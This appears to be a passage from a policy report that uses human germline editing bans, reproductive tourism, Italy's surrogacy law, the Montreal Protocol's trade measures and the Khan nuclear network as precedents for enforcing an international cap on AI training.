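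The medical case for lifting bans is that editing could help a small group of families. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and have a clinic test the embryos and implant one without the disease. Testing does not help when every embryo will be affected, as when both parents have sickle cell disease. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, told CNN that editing might eventually help people for whom testing is not enough, and that talk of designer babies hides this purpose.

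The safety argument against editing has also weakened a little. In 2026 Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli's at Columbia reported using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, on human embryos in the laboratory. Both found that it reduced the risk of the large chromosome errors that CRISPR had caused. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved, had considered embryo editing "a non-starter" six years earlier and now thinks therapeutic use could be possible. But both teams still found embryos in which only some cells carried the edit, and unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. Egli said clinical use was a long way off.

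Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, thinks these problems justify keeping the ban for now. She points out that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without producing a child. She also expects treatment to expand into enhancement, with wealthy parents benefiting first.

Her two objections lead to different kinds of ban. A ban based on safety should end when the technique is safe enough, and governments will disagree about when that is. The first government to decide it is safe would attract patients from the other countries. If the reason is that nobody should design descendants, the ban can last indefinitely, which is the position of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. Japan has left the question open. Its law requires a review within five years, and the Diet's resolution asked for continued study of clinical use, taking account of what other countries do.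 In the United States, Congress blocks clinical trials through a rider that it must renew each year, and some companies have considered working abroad.

### Genome editing as a precedent for AI

In its March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It listed human germline modification among the technologies that society had already paused. A few months earlier, the AI researcher Katja Grace had given the example of genetic manipulation of humans in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was struck that countries had barely pursued this valuable technology, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to avoid it.

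Grace's description fits the evidence outside Europe fairly well. China, Japan and Russia each held back for their own reasons, and no treaty required them to. This is encouraging for anyone who fears a rule is useless until every state has signed it.

The comparison with AI is weak because obeying the genome-editing ban means giving up very little. Few patients need the technique, and most people with a genetic disease in the family have a cheaper alternative. A company that sold edited pregnancies could face lawsuits decades later if the children became ill. Yotova mentions enhanced soldiers as a possible military use, but an army would have to wait about 18 years for its first recruits and could not be sure how they would turn out. AI developers can sell a model within months of training it, and governments already regard AI as militarily important. The rapid growth of rented data centers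 in Johor and Batam shows how much developers will pay to get around a restriction. Nobody has spent a comparable amount on moving embryo editing abroad.

The industry's position also differs. The gene therapy bodies asked for a moratorium because a scandal over edited babies could damage their main business, which is treating patients without altering their descendants. The largest AI companies would be asking for a ban on their main product. Some of their leaders have supported limits on AI, but the companies would have far more to lose than the gene therapy industry did.

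Genome editing is in one respect harder to control than AI training. An IVF clinic with a skilled embryologist and ordinary laboratory supplies could attempt it without being detected by satellites or customs checks, and it has no equivalent of ASML or TSMC whose sales a government could restrict. Regulators would have a better chance of finding a large training run because of the chips and power it needs. The genome-editing ban has held so far mainly because few people wanted to break it, and a training cap would have to rely much more on detection and on control of chips.

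The ban has also not yet been tested by a version of the technique that works well. He Jiankui's experiment was easy for governments to oppose because it was dangerous, medically unnecessary and botched. If base editing becomes reliable, a country that permits it could help couples have healthy children they could not otherwise have, and citizens elsewhere would press their governments to follow. Only then would the bans resemble a cap on AI training, which would have to hold while developers could see the benefits of breaking it.

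The timing of these laws also makes the precedent less reassuring. China and Japan wrote their criminal laws after a scientist had broken the existing guidelines. They could wait that long because the harm was confined to a few children and their families. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that the first violation could be catastrophic for everyone, in which case governments would have to act before it happened.

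## Clinics and companies that go abroad to avoid reproductive bans

For about a decade, doctors and patients have crossed borders for mitochondrial replacement, which gives a child DNA from three people. There is no public record of anyone doing so to make a baby by gene editing, a related technique. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. If those genes carry a serious mutation, an embryologist can move the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way passes the donor's mitochondria on to her own children. Britain allows the technique under licence to prevent mitochondrial disease, while US law in effect forbids it.

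### The 2016 birth in Mexico

In April 2016 a Jordanian couple had a son by mitochondrial replacement. Two of their earlier children had died of Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease. John Zhang, who runs the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, led the medical team. He told reporters that the team had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there.

Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano concluded in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (2017) that Zhang's team had broken Mexican law. Mexico's federal rules allow research on assisted fertilisation only to treat infertility that doctors cannot treat otherwise, and this couple wanted to avoid passing on a disease. They assumed, as most reports did, that the whole procedure took place in Mexico, but Zhang's paper later showed that most of it had taken place in New York.

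| Step | Place | Legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the eggs, moving the chromosomes and fertilising the new eggs | New York | The team had no US permission for a clinical trial |
| Testing and freezing the embryo | New York | The same |
| Shipping the frozen embryo | New York to Guadalajara | The team did not qualify for a US export exemption |
| Thawing the embryo and placing it in the womb | Guadalajara | Mexican research rules, which probably did not apply |

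According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a 2022 comparison of national laws, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano concluded after this disclosure that neither federal nor state law in Mexico applied to what the clinic had done. Some Mexican states protect human life from fertilisation onward, but Zhang's team had replaced the mitochondria before fertilisation, and in another country.

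The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, could act because some of the work took place in New York. In a letter to Zhang dated 4 August 2017, the FDA (2017) classed the modified embryo as a drug and a biological product. Doctors may give patients an unapproved product of this kind only in a trial the agency has allowed, and Zhang had no such trial. He had also exported the embryo without the certification or notice that the export exemptions require.

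On 22 April 2016, 16 days after the birth, Zhang asked the FDA to discuss a trial, and it declined. That month he promised not to use the technique in the United States again, even for procedures abroad, until the agency authorised a trial. His companies still kept advertising it, including as a treatment for age-related infertility. BioEdge reported that New Hope was offering to take women to its Guadalajara clinic for about $80,000.

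After the letter, Zhang took down the website of Darwin Life, his company for selling the procedure, and said he would comply (Genetic Literacy Project, *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*). The letter included no penalty, and according to the 2022 comparison, the FDA had taken no further action. The agency had stopped a New York clinic from making embryos for export, at least publicly. It did not claim authority over the transfer in Guadalajara, whereas BIS claims authority over an American chip for as long as the chip exists.

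### Clinics that do all the work abroad

A clinic can avoid the FDA's objection by making the embryo abroad as well. In January 2017, the Nadiya Clinic in Kyiv reported that an infertile woman had given birth after mitochondrial replacement. It then joined Zhang's team to form Darwin Life-Nadiya, which charged Ukrainian patients about $8,000 and foreigners about $15,000. WHYY's *Clinic claims success in making babies with 3 parents' DNA* mentions a pregnant patient from Sweden and others from Britain, Brazil and Israel. Kyiv was legally safer for the doctors and much cheaper for patients than the New York and Guadalajara route.

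Spanish law lists the fertility techniques that clinics may use, and a new one needs a favourable report from a national commission. The Spanish company Embryotools instead worked with a clinic in Athens, where the Greek regulator approved an infertility trial with 25 women. Spain and Greece are both parties to the Oviedo Convention, but lawyers disagree about whether its ban on changing descendants' genomes covers mitochondrial DNA. Because the treaty did not settle this question, it did not prevent the company from choosing the more permissive country.

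The medical results do not clearly justify the travel. Preliminary data from Kyiv in 2019 showed no benefit for older women. The Greek trial led to six births but had no control group. MIT Technology Review's *Three-parent baby technique could create babies at risk of severe disease* (2023) describes two babies whose share of the mother's mitochondrial genes rose from less than 1% in the embryo to about 50% in one child and 72% in the other. Neither mother carried a mitochondrial disease, so the rise did not put the children at risk of one, but it could have if their mothers had.

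Clinics have continued to sell mitochondrial donation. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* reports that *Nature* found clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine advertising it for infertility in 2026, at more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. In November the medical news site STAT described a British couple who paid an American company, International Fertility Group, tens of thousands of dollars to arrange the procedure in Albania (UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT*). Neither British nor American law would have allowed it for them. Britain permits the procedure at only one centre, and only to prevent disease.

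These patients are also a different group from the one the technique was first meant to help. Mitochondrial disease is rare, whereas many women over 40 have trouble conceiving. This history weakens the reassurance that few families need genome editing, because a clinic abroad can look for customers far beyond those with the strongest medical case.

### What the US spending rider reaches

Congress has blocked both mitochondrial replacement and heritable editing in the United States since December 2015 through a rider, a condition attached to the yearly law that funds the FDA. The rider bars the agency from spending money to acknowledge an application for a trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify an embryo with a heritable genetic change, and any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received". A separate, permanent law requires an authorised trial before anyone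 gives patients an unapproved biological product, so no doctor can lawfully treat any patient with either technique.

Zhang's team made its embryo before the rider existed, since a pregnancy that ended in April 2016 must have begun before December 2015. Zhang avoided the older requirement to ask the FDA for permission. If Congress let the rider lapse, that requirement would remain, and the FDA could still refuse every application.

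The rider does not apply to an American who acts entirely abroad. It limits how the FDA may use its budget, creates no criminal offence and does not mention foreign conduct. The drug laws behind it require some link to the United States, such as making the embryo there or shipping it out. American courts also presume that federal laws apply only within US territory unless Congress indicates otherwise. A doctor from California who edited and implanted an embryo in a country without a ban would therefore probably commit no federal offence.

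The law is less clear for companies that divide the work between countries. The 2017 letter shows that the FDA will act when only the laboratory step takes place in the United States, but it is unclear from the letter what would happen if a company designed its editing molecules in New York, sent them to a foreign clinic and had local staff handle the embryos. The FDA might call the molecules an unapproved product for export, but the company could answer that it had shipped only laboratory materials.

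Patients have even less to fear from the bans. In June 2026 a Florida couple spoke on local television about having children through an overseas procedure that is not legal in the United States (WPLG, *South Florida couple's IVF journey leads to overseas fertility procedure*, 2026). Macintosh argues in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (2026) that the American barriers harm patients and children, and cites recent studies in which the technique helped women after repeated IVF failures. That is a reason to allow controlled trials in the United States, which would produce more informative results than births scattered among private clinics, but it is a weaker reason to offer the technique as a treatment.

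### The embryo-editing companies

Several American startups want to edit embryos for use in pregnancies. In 2025 they included Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

Origin has been the most open about its plans. Its scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations and test which editing tools correct the mutations safely. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Tie said she hopes to gather enough data to convince Congress to lift its ban and to persuade regulators in other countries. If Congress refused, approval from a foreign regulator would let Origin begin lawfully and openly abroad.

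In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had looked into places where embryo editing is legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington had earlier estimated that editing an embryo might cost only a few thousand dollars. Undark reports a broader concern that embryo-editing startups, including Bootstrap Bio, could avoid US law by offering their services in countries with looser rules.

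None of the three has announced an edited pregnancy or opened a clinic abroad. They have little reason to move abroad yet, because the research they need is legal at home. Congress forbids federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but private money can pay for it. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, expects that Preventive will first need to do a great deal of work on embryos in dishes (KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025)). A company can do years of expensive research in San Francisco and go abroad only for the last step, much as an AI developer could run small experiments at home and its largest training run abroad.

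The legal scholar Alta Charo told NPR that she is "very concerned about genome-editing tourism". A clinic abroad could appeal to many couples for whom embryo testing should work in principle but has not yet led to a child. Nicole Ezra, for example, carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer. She and her husband Asaf went through several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without it, and lost the only pregnancy that resulted. They have invested in Origin and given it three embryos with the mutation.

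At least one business has advertised edited babies, though it probably could not supply them. Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically modified babies* (2022) describes a Turkish medical-tourism company whose marketing listed "Gene Editing (GMO Babies)". A hospital chain that appeared in the advertising replied that the practice is illegal in Turkey. The legal position in Northern Cyprus is less certain, because only Turkey recognises its government and different rules may apply there. Treaties are hard to apply to an unrecognised territory, because its government cannot easily join and the recognised government cannot enforce anything there.

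### Italy's law on surrogacy abroad

A government can also pursue its citizens after they travel. Italy has done this for surrogacy, in which a woman carries a pregnancy for other people. Its Law 40 of 2004 punishes anyone who carries out, organises or advertises surrogacy or the sale of eggs, sperm or embryos. The penalties are three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million.

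Italy's Law 169 of 4 November 2024 added one sentence, which makes Italian citizens punishable under Italian law if they commit the surrogacy offence abroad. Università Cattolica's *Surrogacy as a universal crime* gives the text. The sentence applies "with reference to surrogacy", so it does not extend the ban on selling eggs or embryos to acts abroad. It also names only citizens, so it does not cover a foreign doctor, a surrogate in California or a citizen's foreign spouse.

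Verfassungsblog (2024) explains that Italy could already prosecute surrogacy abroad, but only if the justice minister requested it. The new law removed that requirement, which had kept such cases rare, but created no new offence and raised no penalty. Supporters' description of surrogacy as a "universal crime" is misleading because Italy is using nationality jurisdiction, which other states accept much more readily than universal jurisdiction.

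The *Universal Crime of Surrogacy Statement* (2024), from the Italian campaign group Associazione Luca Coscioni, sets out the main objections to Law No. 169/2024. It says that about 70 jurisdictions allow some form of surrogacy, and that the law breaks the principle of double criminality, under which a state punishes conduct abroad only if it is also a crime where it happened. EUWONDER's *The Universal Criminalization of Surrogacy*, a legal commentary from Pisa, also finds that the law conflicts with national and international principles. Prosperi (2026), in *Open Reflections Starting From the New Regulation on Surrogacy (Law No. 169/2024)*, defends the law as compatible with the Italian constitution on the grounds that it protects vulnerable women from exploitation and children from being treated as goods.

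Double criminality is a strong principle, but states make exceptions to it, notably for the sexual abuse of children abroad. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether surrogacy is serious enough to justify an exception. It is hard to argue that it is when Britain, the Netherlands, Portugal and Canada all allow unpaid surrogacy. Two years after the law passed, there appears to have been no reported conviction under the extension and no Constitutional Court ruling on its validity.

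### French and German rules on scientists abroad

Under Article 113-6 of the French penal code, French criminal law covers any *crime*, the most serious category of offence, that a French citizen commits abroad. It covers lesser offences only if the country where they took place also punishes them. Reproductive cloning and organised eugenic selection are both *crimes*, punishable by up to 30 years in prison. A French scientist who cloned a child in a country without a ban could therefore still be prosecuted in France. It is much less clear that editing one couple's embryo would count as organised selection.

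Germany's criminal code generally covers a German's conduct abroad only if the act is also punishable there, or if no state has criminal authority over the place. But under section 9, a person who assists from Germany commits an offence even if the main act is lawful where it happens. A German embryologist who edited an embryo in a permissive country might therefore escape punishment, while a colleague who guided the work by video call from Munich might not.

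This rule worried German stem cell researchers, who feared prosecution for joining projects that were legal abroad. In 2008 parliament amended the stem cell law so that its penalties cover only cells in Germany. Any state that wants to stop its engineers from helping with a training run elsewhere faces a similar problem. A broad rule on assistance closes a gap, but it also covers ordinary scientific cooperation, and the researchers affected will lobby against it.

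### Proof, children and unequal enforcement

The most practical difficulty with the Italian law is getting evidence. The clinic, the contract and the surrogate are all abroad, in a country that considers the arrangement lawful and has little reason to help. The Week's *Italy passes strict ban on international surrogacy* mentions the difficulty of getting proof and the risk of diplomatic tension.

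The child is often the easiest evidence of surrogacy abroad to find. Parents who return to Italy usually ask the local authorities to register the foreign birth certificate, which gives the child access to parental care, healthcare and schooling. Since the 2024 law, that request may also alert a prosecutor. BioNews' *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families* noted soon after the law passed that nobody yet knew how the authorities would apply it. Parents who fear prosecution may not register the child at all. Rouleau-Dick, Tesfaye and Conti (2026), in *Italy’s 2024 Universal Criminalisation of Surrogacy*, ask whether the law increases the risk of statelessness, which can arise when a child has no nationality from the country of birth and the parents do not claim their own nationality for the child.

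Courts have tried to separate the child's legal status from the parents' conduct. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights advised that a child born through surrogacy abroad must have some way to gain legal recognition of the intended mother, though adoption can be enough. In 2025 Italy's Constitutional Court ruled that both women in a couple can be the legal parents of a child born in Italy after assisted reproduction abroad (JURIST, *Italy constitutional court affirms parental rights of same-sex mothers*, 2025). The ruling did not concern surrogacy, but the same reasoning would allow Italy to fine parents who use surrogacy abroad and still recognise the child.

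Enforcement is also likely to be uneven. When two men register a baby, officials can tell that someone else gave birth, but a man and a woman can claim that she gave birth abroad. The Nightly's *Italy expands its ban on surrogacy to overseas* reports critics' view that the law targets same-sex couples. Even if prosecutors acted without prejudice, they would find male couples who broke the law much more easily than couples of a man and a woman.

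These problems would be smaller for AI training. A company that trains a large model abroad leaves evidence such as contracts, payments and electricity bills, and many employees know what it did. Its home government can also ban the finished model from the market, whereas no decent government would exclude a child born through a banned procedure. Double criminality would be just as much of an obstacle, though, because a country that welcomed the data center would have no reason to hand over its records.

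Zhang's case supports the call by Tsutomu Sawai, the Hiroshima bioethicist, for countries to coordinate their bans. In a letter to the FDA in April 2016, Zhang implied that he had already used the technique in the United States for a procedure abroad, but the public learned where the embryo came from only when he published his paper about a year later. A duty to share such information could have alerted Mexican regulators much sooner. But the Greek trial and the British licences were deliberate decisions by governments that thought the technique acceptable, and better communication would not have changed them. Those governments would have to reverse their decisions to join a shared rule, so supporters of coordination would have to offer them something in return or make staying outside less attractive.

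## The Montreal Protocol and trade with states outside it

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted in September 1987, penalised states that stayed out and later paid developing countries to join. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. These chemicals destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation, a cause of skin cancer. Every state has since joined. By contrast, governments that allow a reproductive technique usually lose nothing by staying out of a shared ban on it.

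The negotiators knew that factories could move to countries without limits and do the same damage. The Protocol therefore limits each party's consumption as well as its production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that limiting consumption reduces leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to unrestricted countries. A party that closes its CFC factory and imports the same amount has not cut its consumption. But a non-party could still make CFCs for itself and other non-parties, so the negotiators added trade measures.

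### The trade rules in Article 4

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, in the current text published by the United Nations Environment Programme, begins by requiring each party to ban imports of the original list of chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990. That list covered the main CFCs and the halons used in fire extinguishers. Later paragraphs extend the ban to chemicals that parties added afterwards.

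Since 1 January 1993, parties have also had to ban exports of the original chemicals to non-parties. The 1987 version placed this ban only on developing countries that had joined. Industrial countries could keep exporting to non-parties, but from 1993 they would no longer be able to subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. A 1990 amendment extended the ban to all parties.

The third rule covers products that contain the chemicals. In 1991 the parties agreed on a list that included refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans, and parties that accepted it had to stop importing the listed goods from non-parties. This put pressure on countries that made no CFCs but exported refrigerators or cars with air conditioning.

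Article 4 also required the parties to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the parties concluded that such a ban was "not feasible" at that stage (UNEP, *Decision V/17*), and they never adopted one. A customs officer can test the coolant in a refrigerator, but a clean circuit board carries little evidence of how the factory cleaned it. The European Commission has the same difficulty checking whether a developer respected copyright opt-outs during training.

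Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and must not provide new subsidies or credit for exports that would help non-parties produce them. They may still supply equipment for recycling the chemicals or producing alternatives.

Under paragraph 8, a non-party is exempt from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to prove it. A ten-member committee checked the data, according to IIASA, a research institute in Austria. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a 1992 decision on Colombia, which joined a year later. Because of the exemption, the bans penalized states for using the chemicals, and a state that complied could avoid them without joining.

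Paragraph 9 defines a non-party separately for each chemical, so a state that ratified the 1987 treaty but not a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment added. The parties could therefore strengthen the treaty without losing the trade penalty, since each amendment carried its own penalty.

### Later deadlines and the Multilateral Fund

Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to meet the original limits. Industrial countries eventually had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries had to do the same by 2010. Barrett contrasts this shared end point with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set no emission limits for developing countries.

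China and India stayed out at first, partly because they did not want to pay for replacing a technology that rich countries had used for decades. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which became permanent two years later. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* explains that industrial countries must cover "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. If a refrigerator factory costs $10 million with CFCs and $12 million with a substitute, the Fund would cover up to $2 million. Developing countries have the same voting power as the donors. By July 2007, according to Barrett, donors had contributed $2.27 billion.

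### From 30 parties to universal membership

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* lists each party's ratification date. Membership grew as follows, counting only parties that still exist.

| End of year | Parties | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and most of Western Europe had ratified |
| 1989 | 52 | |
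| 1990 | 65 | The import ban began and the parties agreed to create the Fund |
| 1991 | 73 | China joined in June |
| 1992 | 96 | South Korea joined in February and India in June |
| 1993 | 130 | The export ban began |
| 1995 | 150 | |
| 2000 | 174 | |
| 2009 | 196 | Timor-Leste completed universal membership |
| 2019 | 198 | Palestine joined; South Sudan had joined in 2012 |

UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009) dates Timor-Leste's ratification to 16 September, exactly 22 years after the Protocol opened for signature. Membership grew fastest in 1992 and 1993, when 57 parties joined, although a few were new states from the former Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia.

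### Why joining can depend on who else has joined

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that the trade measures changed countries' incentives. Normally, each country has a reason to leave the cost of protecting the ozone layer to others, whatever the others do. Barrett calls Montreal a coordination agreement because it made each country's best choice depend on what the others chose. State of the Planet (2019), a Columbia University publication, contrasts Montreal with the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which countries make pledges knowing that nobody will punish them if they fall short.

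Suppose ten identical countries sell each other refrigerators, and trade with each partner is worth 1 to a country. A country that joins the treaty gives up CFCs, losing 4 but providing a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Without a trade ban, joining leaves a country 3 worse off whatever the others do. No country joins, although each would gain 6 if all ten did.

Now suppose members stop trading with non-members. If *z* other countries have joined, a country that joins receives *z* + 1 in ozone benefits and *z* in trade, and pays 4, for a net gain of 2*z* − 3. A country that stays out receives *z* in ozone benefits and 9 − *z* from trade with the other outsiders, for a total of 9 regardless of *z*.

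| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 |

A country is better off joining only if at least seven others have joined. Membership can therefore settle at zero or at all ten countries, and all ten prefer full membership.

The treaty still needs enough members to pass the tipping point. In the example, its drafters could delay its entry into force until eight countries had ratified it, so that no early member would lose by joining. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) attributes the protocol's success at coordination to a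 minimum of this kind.

A laboratory experiment also tested the idea. In one version of the game, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to the public good, while in the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes passed the tipping point. Groups in the first version tried the link more often but were less likely to coordinate successfully, and groups in the second did better overall. A few governments that cut off trade on their own, hoping others will follow, therefore risk ending up with neither trade nor a treaty.

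A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt the threat. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because, without a ban, parties would have lost production to non-parties and gained little for the ozone layer. He adds that no party ever had to carry it out. That is broadly true of the largest developing countries, which joined before the export ban began, but the import ban took effect in 1990, when most states were still outside the protocol.

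### What persuaded states to join

The ratification dates cannot separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the money, because governments were considering both in the early 1990s. In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) used these dates to estimate how each government's decision affected the others. Barrett and Dannenberg cite his work as showing that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction. This is the best statistical support for Barrett's account, but it comes from a model of how governments decide, and nobody can observe what they would have done without Article 4.

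Other studies found that the trade measures were part of the reason states joined. Duncan Brack concluded in a report on the trade provisions that they contributed significantly to attracting members. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, studied Thailand, India and South Korea and found that trade measures and assistance worked best together, and that their effects varied between countries. South Korea was a major exporter of refrigerators and cars, so it had more to lose from the product ban than India did. India produced CFCs itself and sold mainly to its own market, so it had more reason to hold out for money.

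Cheap substitutes probably mattered most at the start. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to the available replacements, strong scientific agreement, and benefits large enough to justify some influential states acting alone. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", since the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. Without these advantages, the large producers might never have agreed to the treaty. Substitutes explain less well why countries with a CFC industry and little to gain from protecting the ozone layer also joined.

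### Whether the trade bans were legal

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally requires a member to treat goods from all other members equally. A trade ban that applied only to states outside the Protocol seemed to conflict with this rule. Article XX(b) makes an exception for measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably.

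UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) shows that, before the treaty was adopted, the negotiators' sub-group on trade provisionally concluded that the GATT exception would allow different treatment of non-parties. The exemption for complying non-parties strengthened the argument, because a state that met the same limits could keep trading without joining. The argument remains strong, but no trade tribunal has confirmed it. No government brought a formal GATT or World Trade Organization case against the trade bans, and universal membership has left almost nobody to bring one.

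### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious known breach of the Protocol happened in a country that was a party to it. Production of CFC-11, once commonly used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that its concentration in the atmosphere had been falling more slowly since 2012, which meant that emissions had increased.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China, using frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Certain winds carry pollution from the mainland to both stations, and the researchers used models of air movement to work out where it came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year (± 3,000) higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This accounted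 for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The researchers thought new production was the likely cause.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reached a similar conclusion from its own investigation in 2018, which found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in the Chinese foam industry (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). Chinese authorities identified and closed some illegal production sites.

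The emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) estimated them at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 7,200 tonnes a year of 2008–2012. Foam and equipment in the region may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, equal to more than 15 years of emissions at the 2008–2012 rate. Even so, Park and colleagues thought the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists reported the problem in time and China acted.

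Article 4 did not help here, because it applies only to trade with non-parties. China was a party, the producers were breaking its law, and only its government could close their factories. Foreign scientists could identify the region without permission to enter China, but only because two stations happened to be downwind. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the rest of the global increase, because many parts of the world have too few stations. The first public report came five years after the rise began.

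### What carries over to AI chips

In some ways, AI chips are better suited to trade restrictions than CFCs were. Several developing countries could make CFCs by the late 1980s, but most countries that want large data centers must import their chips and depend on a handful of companies for them. At least one draft AI treaty would deny chips to countries that do not join. The penalty could also be large, because those countries would lose chips for hospitals, banks and ordinary software as well as for training runs above the cap.

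An exemption like the one in paragraph 8 would also be useful, because a state that did not want to sign could keep its supply of chips by accepting the same limits and inspections. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, cannot join most treaties, so an AI agreement would need an arrangement like this.

A trade ban on chips would take longer to hurt a country than a ban on CFCs. Refrigerators leak and need new coolant, so a country without CFC imports would soon notice. Chips already in a Malaysian data center would keep working for years after the supply stopped. Parties could refuse to buy access to a model that a non-party had trained above the cap, but customs officers would find software or a drug design produced with that model as hard to identify as circuit boards made with CFCs.

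The larger difference is that a training cap would require states to give up more than the Montreal Protocol did. A refrigerator with a substitute coolant still keeps food cold, but a smaller training run may not produce a model that can do the same work. CFCs had little military value, whereas governments already compete over AI for military reasons. In the ten-country example, if the cost of joining rises from 4 to 12, a country does better outside even when all nine others have joined. Tripling the value of trade with each partner restores the tipping point at seven others. A training cap would therefore need a much more severe trade penalty than Montreal did, and that penalty would have the least effect on countries that can make their own chips.

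Money could help persuade countries to join an AI training treaty, as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund helped persuade China and India, but it would have to compensate them for lost national power as well as higher costs. The Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries would be much harder to copy. The ozone layer could tolerate some extra use of the controlled chemicals by countries that had used little, but a country exempt from a training cap for ten years would be an obvious place to train the models the treaty was meant to prevent.

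## Nuclear and chemical weapons law: binding every state and following nationals abroad

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive to stay outside. Governments have gone further against nuclear and chemical weapons, because a single outsider, or a single company, could do enormous harm. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state, including those outside the relevant treaties, to pass laws against private trade in these weapons. It acted after investigators exposed a network that had supplied nuclear equipment through countries whose laws did not forbid it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires its parties to punish their own citizens for working on chemical weapons abroad.

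### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory. He equipped it by discreetly buying parts, mostly in Europe, and later sold the technology. According to CBS News, he confessed in February 2004 to leaking it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Libya placed the largest order. It wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, according to *AQ Khan Redux* from the British defence think tank RUSI. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. Khan's associates had to buy or make about a million parts, and they spread the work across several countries.

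The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes one part of the supply chain. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and a close associate of Khan, ordered components worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time) from Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff. He told the company that they were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, supervised production, took back the drawings as the staff finished each component, and is said to have removed his computer's hard disk when he left. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, in grades that needed no permit, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. It sent the finished parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

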